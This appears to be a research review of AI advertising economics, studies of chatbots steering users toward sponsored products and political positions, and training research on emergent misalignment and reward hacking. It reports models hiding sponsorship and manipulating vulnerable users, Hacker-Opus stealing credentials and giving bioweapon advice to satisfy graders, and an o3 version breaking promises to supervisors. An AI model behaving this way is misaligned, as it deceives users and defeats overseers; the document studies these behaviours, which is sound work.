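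OpenAI reports advertising revenue as an annual rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. The rate was $100 million in March, $1 billion by 31 August and $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). In early December, Friar said it had reached $3 billion. That figure was based on a single day's revenue, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* from 聯合新聞網. The day was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest of the year for American retailers.

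In April OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It will probably miss the first target. Even if advertisements had earned money at the August rate from their launch until the end of August, and at the Cyber Monday rate for the rest of the year, they would bring in only about $1.6 billion. OpenAI was reportedly forecasting total revenue of $280 billion for 2030, so meeting the second target would raise advertising's share of revenue from about 2.5 per cent in August 2026 to more than a third.

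OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) sets out the company's rules:

- Advertisements are always labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers.
- Advertising does not influence the answers.
- Advertisers can't see people's private conversations.
- Users can control how far OpenAI personalises the advertisements.

These rules still allow OpenAI to choose advertisements based on the current conversation and, in some countries and with some settings, on the person's other use of ChatGPT. Most campaigns now charge advertisers by the click or aim for an outcome such as a sale. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to prefer conversations that lead to purchases, even if no advertiser affects an answer. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could, depending on what that means, make the separation between advertisements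 and answers harder to see. Researchers can test in experiments how chatbots behave when they serve advertisers, but outsiders can't easily check whether ChatGPT follows these rules, just as they can't easily check Google's rankings for bias.

OpenAI argues that advertising helps keep ChatGPT free for people who can't or won't pay. This is a serious argument, since a free assistant is worth most to people with little money for tutors or professional advice. So far advertising contributes little, earning about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users at the August rate. If it earned $100 billion a year, that would be about $100 for each of today's users, which might be far more than free access costs. OpenAI could spend any surplus on other things, including training more capable models.

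### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic has kept advertising out of Claude and says it wants users to have a workspace without it. Its first Super Bowl campaign attacked OpenAI's decision to run ads, according to Mint. Refusing ads gives Anthropic one less reason to steer users towards particular products, but it costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI. Free access to Claude used at most $640 million of compute in the first half of 2026, or about 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so revenue from business customers can easily cover it.

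Anthropic's position is therefore only weak evidence of what it would do if it had a billion free users and slower growth in business sales. Selling AI to businesses also creates bad incentives. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model uses more tokens than necessary, although business customers can compare bills and switch to a competitor.

### Where the compute goes

Anthropic filed a public prospectus in October 2026, before a planned share sale. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last two rows are the article's own estimates.

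| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Training, research and internal use rose from about 52 to 66 per cent of compute spending. This is what one would expect if AI companies are prioritising AI research. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could probably have sold more to customers by doing less research, and decided not to.

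The figure for research combines training, research and internal use. Training creates a model rather than using one, and research includes experiments that might involve little help from AI. Only internal use, such as engineers writing code with Claude, is deployment, and the filing doesn't give its share. The $5.93 billion is therefore good evidence that Anthropic puts a lot of compute into developing AI, but it shows little about how much of that development AI does.

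Research spending is also partly preparation for future products. Much of the work done in early 2025 went into models that customers used later, when Anthropic had many more customers. If the delay is one year, the $1.20 billion spent on research in the first half of 2025 should be compared with the $2.38 billion spent on serving paying customers a year later, which makes research about a third of the total. The accounts instead compare research with customer spending in the same half-year, which makes research about 70 per cent of the total in 2026. The one-year delay is a guess, but any fast-growing company that invests ahead of its sales will seem to spend an unusually large share on research. If Anthropic's growth slowed, the share would probably fall even if the company valued research as much as before.

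Anthropic now depends on that growth. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, and made an operating loss of $567 million. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), compute made up more than half of its operating expenses over the first nine months. Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI (2026) points out that its annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover spending on this scale. Money already committed to research therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to sell AI for as much ordinary work as it can.

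### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The public figures for OpenAI are less detailed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10 per cent of that paid for the final training of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Final training took about 23 per cent of such spending at MiniMax and about 12 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. All three companies therefore used most of their research compute to find out what to build. AI agents that ran experiments more efficiently could save a developer a lot of money, even if final training cost as much as before.

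OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. Its revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so investors were paying for some of the compute in the hope of future uses. The company's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Neither compute total separates serving customers from research.

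Google and Meta use much of their compute for older businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its Cloud division, which rents computers to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta divided its compute about equally between developing advanced AI and choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. The share for advanced AI has probably grown since then.

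Anthropic's accounts are a poor guide to AI as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI together had a fifth of the world's total, and each used two-thirds of its share for training, research and internal use, those uses would account for only 13 per cent of the total. But the two companies' share is growing. If their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80 per cent of the total within five years.

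### Why the measures disagree

Suppose an AI company handles 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them, people on free or cheap plans ask for everyday help. These conversations bring in $10 and use $10 of compute. The other 100 are long tasks for businesses, which bring in $90 and use $20 of compute. The company spends another $60 on compute for training and research. Everyday help is 90 per cent of conversations, business work is 90 per cent of revenue, and training and research are two-thirds of compute. All three figures are correct, but anyone who quotes just one can make it look as if the company mainly provides everyday help, works for businesses, or does training and research.

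| Measure | Use that looks largest | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Everyday help on ChatGPT, explanations and documents on Claude | Most business use, coding agents, the length and importance of each task |
| Tool downloads | Software development | Private tools, and whether anyone used the tool |
| Revenue | Work for businesses | Free use, internal use, and benefits that customers don't pay for |
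| Compute spending | Training and research at Anthropic, customers and older services at Google | The value of the results, and how much of the research AI did itself |

Each measure helps assess a different part of the risk. Conversation counts help estimate how many people a chatbot fault would reach, and tool downloads help track how often developers let agents act. Revenue helps predict whose wishes will influence training and who will pay for the next model. Compute spending is the best of the four for judging how much effort goes into making AI more capable.

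Usage records and company accounts are poor measures of science. Tasks from the life, physical and social sciences made up between 4 and 8 per cent of use on the six AI services that Stein compared. Those fields employ about 0.5 per cent of the world's workers, so their share of AI use is roughly ten times their share of workers, although some of that use may be students' coursework. A major discovery, like the protein structures that DeepMind released for free, might barely affect any of these totals.

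These measures don't separate out military use either. An armed force's payments would appear as ordinary business revenue, and the published ChatGPT statistics leave out accounts that organisations manage.

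## Experiments with chatbots that serve advertisers

OpenAI has a financial reason to prefer conversations that end in a purchase. To test what a chatbot would do if advertisers could influence its answers, researchers have told models to promote particular products. Most models did so, and many people followed their recommendations without noticing any bias. The experiments are weaker evidence about ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI says it keeps advertisements separate from answers.

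### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The software randomly picked a fifth of the books it showed and treated them as sponsored.

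The last column of the table shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
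| Persuasion | Followed an instruction to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | Followed an instruction to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot changed the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share. All five models were about equally persuasive.

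The chatbots rarely lied. On average, they wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and they often added warnings to the others or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these warnings and flat descriptions. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. But a rule against false claims wouldn't cover most of what the chatbots did.

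The effect of the labels is uncertain. The rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and Salvi and colleagues ran the two conditions in separate studies a few weeks apart. The margins of error suggest that labels could have had any effect from a slight increase in the rate to a reduction of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the rate far above its level with neutral descriptions.

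In the unlabelled persuasion condition, only 22 per cent of people noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had made people genuinely interested in the sponsored books. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were just as suitable as the others, since the software had picked them at random from those that matched each request. A real advertiser may be paying to sell something worse or more expensive. With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

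The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the $1 again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people's choices, but little evidence that this left them worse off.

### Seven conflicts of interest

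Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models recommend when the sponsored option is clearly worse for the user. In most of their tests, the model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The researchers wrote the users' messages and ran each combination of model and user 100 times. The main test covered 23 models, and some of the other tests covered fewer.

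| Conflict | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Recommend a cheap flight, or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price | 18 of 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| Book the flight the user asked for, or bring up a sponsored alternative | All brought up the alternative at least sometimes, GPT-5.1 in 88% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 100% |
| Describe both flights fairly, or favour the sponsored one | None gave false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably 96% of the time |
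| Disclose the sponsorship, or leave it out | They left it out 65% of the time on average |
| Mention the sponsored flight's higher price, or leave it out | They left it out 21% of the time on average |
| Just solve a maths problem, or also promote a study service | All solved it, but Gemini 3 Pro added a promotion in 39% of answers and GPT-5.1 in none |
| Leave out a harmful service, or recommend it | Nine of ten recommended a payday lender in more than 60% of cases |

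Models differed much more here than in the e-book experiment, which directly ordered them to persuade, while these instructions left them some choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. None of these four models protected users in every test. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time.

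More capable models aren't reliably more loyal to users. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Instructions to serve only the customer helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, when given such instructions, often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

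The researchers also varied the user's apparent income through details such as the person's job. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64 per cent of the time and to poorer users 49 per cent of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told models the user's wealth and the site's commission, then fitted this equation to their choices:

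log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences be added together. Here α is the model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's loss and γ is the weight it gives to the company's gain. An extra $700 is 14 per cent of a user's wealth if they have $5,000, but only 0.35 per cent if they have $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. They therefore seem to have treated sponsorship as a request to follow unless it would hurt the user badly, rather than trying to earn the company as much as possible.

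It makes some sense to worry less about a rich person's $700, but that person still gets nothing for it. Models also still recommended the expensive flight to users who couldn't afford it, on average 21 per cent of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper flight and 31 per cent when the user could afford neither.

The loan test is the most serious. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions named payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 per cent of cases. The instructions said to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so they do not excuse the other nine models' recommendations.

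### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten models with published weights and two older OpenAI models. The models with published weights recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. When the user's message also included a short request to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1 per cent and zero respectively.

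The table may not account for most of the reduction. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, reduced the rate to 2.4 per cent for the ten models and 6.5 per cent for the OpenAI models. Telling the chatbot to act as an independent travel adviser worked less well, with rates of 20 and 17 per cent. So the request probably works mainly because it gives the model a clear rule for choosing. Such a rule is easy to give for flights, but someone choosing a mortgage or a school may not know what rule to give. A table also won't reveal an option that the chatbot has left out.

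Users must also know that they need a defence, and in the e-book experiment fewer than a quarter of people noticed the unlabelled persuasion. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons, and expect price-comparison sites to limit how much chatbots can overcharge. They don't think either would help the borrower in the loan test much, because that borrower is in no position to shop around. The ten models mentioned payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These counts include any warnings against the lenders, which the researchers estimate inflate the totals by less than 2 per cent.

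The percentages in the replication also depended heavily on the scoring method. Another AI model, the judge, read each answer and decided which flight the answer recommended. On the same answers, the sponsored rate was 47 per cent with one judge and 71 per cent with another. In an early attempt, it was 4.7 per cent because a software setting cut the judge off before it gave a verdict. The rate fell sharply after the request for a table whichever judge was used, so that result is much more reliable than any single percentage.

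### How close the experiments are to real products

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to promote something, which OpenAI's rules don't allow in ChatGPT's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that the main AI products that carried advertisements in May 2026 kept them visibly separate from the AI's own text. Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a product that auctioned places inside an answer. The separate advertisements are most like the placement conditions in the e-book experiment, which had small effects.

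ChatGPT would become more like the persuasion conditions if OpenAI sold influence over its recommendations. Sam Altman has said letting companies pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. He was more open to transaction fees that don't alter recommendations. But even a uniform percentage fee creates a conflict of interest. If OpenAI took 2 per cent of every sale, it would earn $26 from a $1,300 flight and $13 from a $650 one, so it would have a reason to favour the expensive flight even if no one sponsored it.

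OpenAI is already testing a product with some similarities to the labelled persuasion condition. It announced Sponsored Agents in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can talk to an AI agent that represents the business, and the business chooses what information the agent draws on. OpenAI's Colleen Coulter described such agents as the future of AI advertising, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. The conversation is labelled and separate from ChatGPT's own answers, and people may be more careful with an agent that openly represents one seller than participants were with a chatbot that seemed to be comparing books for them.

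The experiments apply more to other companies' chatbots than to ChatGPT. A travel site that builds its assistant on another company's model can already write instructions like those Wu and colleagues used, and its customers wouldn't see them. The site already earns commission on what it sells, so it needs no new kind of advertising to profit from them.

A company could also influence shoppers' choices through the questions its chatbot asks, without changing the system that recommends products. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, question simulated shoppers before a separate system recommended a product. In one example, one pair of headphones is more comfortable, the other is better in a different respect, and their batteries are equally good. If the chatbot asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper may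 truthfully answer comfort and be recommended the comfortable pair, even if the feature the chatbot didn't ask about matters most to them.

When Li instructed the model to ask one-sided questions like this, the sponsored product's share of choices rose from 40 to 70 per cent. The system making the recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored, so an audit of that system alone would have found no bias. When Li instead told the model that the platform would profit from one product and asked it to stay helpful, no choices changed. That is mildly reassuring, but the test had only 40 cases and no real shoppers.

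Commercial pressure could weaken the separation between advertisements and answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that labeling an advertisement inside an answer may make it read less smoothly and feel intrusive, which gives companies a reason to make labels less obvious. The main commercial pressure against this is that customers who feel manipulated may leave, but that can protect users only if enough of them notice the manipulation.

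### Political persuasion and catastrophic scale

Biased shopping advice could do a lot of damage without being catastrophic. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. If a tenth of them each lost $50 a year by following biased advice, they would lose $6 billion. That is more than California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophe, but the threshold applies to a single incident. The losses would be small for most people, and companies and regulators could stop the harm once they found the cause. Bad advice to take out a payday loan could ruin a family's finances, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival or its control over AI.

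The experiments therefore mainly show a conflict between a chatbot's loyalty to users and its loyalty to advertisers. The same ability to steer people could cause a catastrophe only if it affected something much more important than shopping, such as who governs a country or whether people keep control of AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on political persuasion. It reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with human persuaders. Three of the experiments were about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about something unrelated did. AI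 moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its average message had 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth would therefore lose little by making claims up.

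AI can also affect what people do. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more than people who had talked about something unrelated, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But getting someone to act may take different methods from changing their opinion, so a large effect on attitudes doesn't imply an equally large effect on votes.

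Most of the persuasion wore off over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was AI's effect on donations. A campaign could get around this by contacting voters just before an election or by talking to them repeatedly, although nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Getting voters to talk would also be difficult, because the participants were paid volunteers and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes chatting with a campaign.

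The number of voters a chatbot reaches could matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose ten million people vote, and a campaign gets 100,000 of them into a long conversation that makes 5 per cent switch to its candidate. Those conversations change the margin by 10,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent of the total. A chatbot that five million voters already used could have the same effect by changing the vote of one user in a thousand. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements in conversations about politics, but the owner of a popular chatbot could influence its political answers without selling any advertising.

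Rival campaigns with equally good AI might largely cancel out each other's effects, but that wouldn't limit the influence of the companies that supply the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer might use that influence to weaken regulation of its own work, or a government might use it to stay in power. Either could contribute to a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would probably also require control of institutions such as courts, elections or the army. These experiments give no evidence about how easily AI could help someone gain that control.

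Persuasion could also make AI harder to control, if a misaligned system talked its overseers out of restricting it or shutting it down. The results make this more plausible, because AI persuaded people better than experts did and its success mostly did not depend on accurate claims. But safety staff know that a system may be trying to mislead them, and they can check its claims against logs and tests. The models in these experiments also argued for positions researchers had assigned them, so the experiments are better evidence about what people could do with a persuasive AI than about whether an AI would pursue its own aims.

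## Experiments on whether training for one purpose changes wider behaviour

In the experiments with advertisers, researchers told chatbots to promote particular products. A company could also train a model on sales results without asking it to mislead anyone. If misleading pitches sell better, the model might learn to write them and might also start misleading people in other work. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects. They have also found that training on coding or arithmetic can teach unwanted behaviour.

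### Training on the choices of customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, each model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 electronic products from real Amazon descriptions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. In the election task, the models wrote campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and in the social media task, posts about news articles.

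El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model only on the message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, which might help it learn why a message had succeeded. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check all the messages for misconduct.

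| Misconduct | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign messages | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
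| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Misconduct increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was "at least 78".

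Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. The training also barely improved Qwen's sales, since its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.1 per cent of the time.

In the social media results, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts after text feedback but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's. Both models became more popular with the simulated readers, so training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful.

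The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining some results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. After rejection fine-tuning, deception rose by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism, though Qwen gained only 2.4 per cent in votes in that run. The social media figures all come from one model and one method. The "increases in sales" are percentage points above an even split between two pitches, so they don't show that customers would buy more in total.

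Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the added misconduct might come from further training of any kind. The experiment is reasonable evidence that competition for an audience can make small models somewhat less honest, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial product.

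### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can also train on whether users press a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded them for it. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

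Selective manipulation is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a tester who tries the model with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones, and the model would then seem harmless. Among a billion users, 20 million would be vulnerable. Williams and Carroll also warn that two remedies, further safety training and using another AI to filter out bad answers, are less promising than they seem.

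Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and companies don't train on approval alone. Approval can also reward milder faults, such as flattery, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) suggests that human raters are to blame for Claude's habit of opening answers like clickbait, which persists even when users ask it to stop.

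### Emergent misalignment

El and Zou looked for misconduct in the same tasks they had used for training. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found, more surprisingly, that models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. One model suggested that a bored user take expired medicines, and proposed theft and violence as ways to make money. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to many unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

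The apparent reason for the bad behaviour affects whether it spreads. In the same research, models trained to write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class didn't become malicious more generally. One explanation is that training on unexplained sabotage teaches a model to act like a malicious character, while the class gives the same code an innocent purpose. Training on harmless behaviour can also have wider effects. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, some of the same researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century views about women.

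Later work has confirmed these effects but found them uneven and hard to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied widely between test questions. They could partly predict a model's score on each question from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, so some of the variation comes from what the model had already learned. Changing the learning schedule didn't improve alignment without making the model worse at the narrow task.

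Earlier training can also change what a model learns from identical examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on the same preferences about cheese. One had previously been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then favoured pro-American policies, while the second preferred affordable art and fashion.

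Forecasters have had limited success in predicting which behaviours will spread. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest to predict how fine-tuning a model on each of 24 traits would affect the others. The best outside entry scored 0.36, where 0 meant no useful information and 0.85 was the highest achievable. Counting its blank answers as predictions of no effect lowered its score to 0.28.

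Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for wellbeing to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking in other fields. How carefully a company trains a medical assistant or a sales agent might therefore affect how honest its model is in other work.

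### Cheating on graded tasks

Developers rarely train a model on sabotage deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on the company's real coding tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. The effect shrank when they prevented the cheating, added varied safety training, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last method, called inoculation prompting, gives the bad behaviour an innocent explanation, as the cybersecurity class did in Betley's research.

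Attempts to reproduce this result with published models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom got models to cheat consistently, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that cheated without becoming severely misaligned. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the team couldn't get high rates of cheating from any reinforcement learning it could afford to study. This suggests that findings from the largest companies are hard for outsiders to check.

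Anthropic then ran a much larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments where they knew a model could cheat. In simulated computer security tests, Hacker-Opus stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack in these tests. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

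When there was no clear grader, however, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. The misbehaviour therefore spread to other graded tasks, but not as widely as it seemed to in Betley's experiment. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary conversations but less so for agents, because much of their work resembles a graded task, and because anyone who can make a dangerous request look like a test might get past the model's refusals.

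### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a high score, as long as the score rewards the right behaviour. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, the process that scores its work. OpenAI also counts a monitor that watches a model after release as a grader.

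Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set said the reverse. If the copies behaved differently, the researchers could see whether each had followed the grader or the leaders.

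They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
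|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents that favoured finishing the task, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. The 9 per cent figure is more revealing, because it shows that the late version became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said the company's leaders preferred it to finish the task. Its honesty seemed to depend mostly on what would earn a good score. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

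Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the training. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other authorities, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to instructions in general. The shift towards the grader was clear in short programming problems but weaker in some longer tasks.

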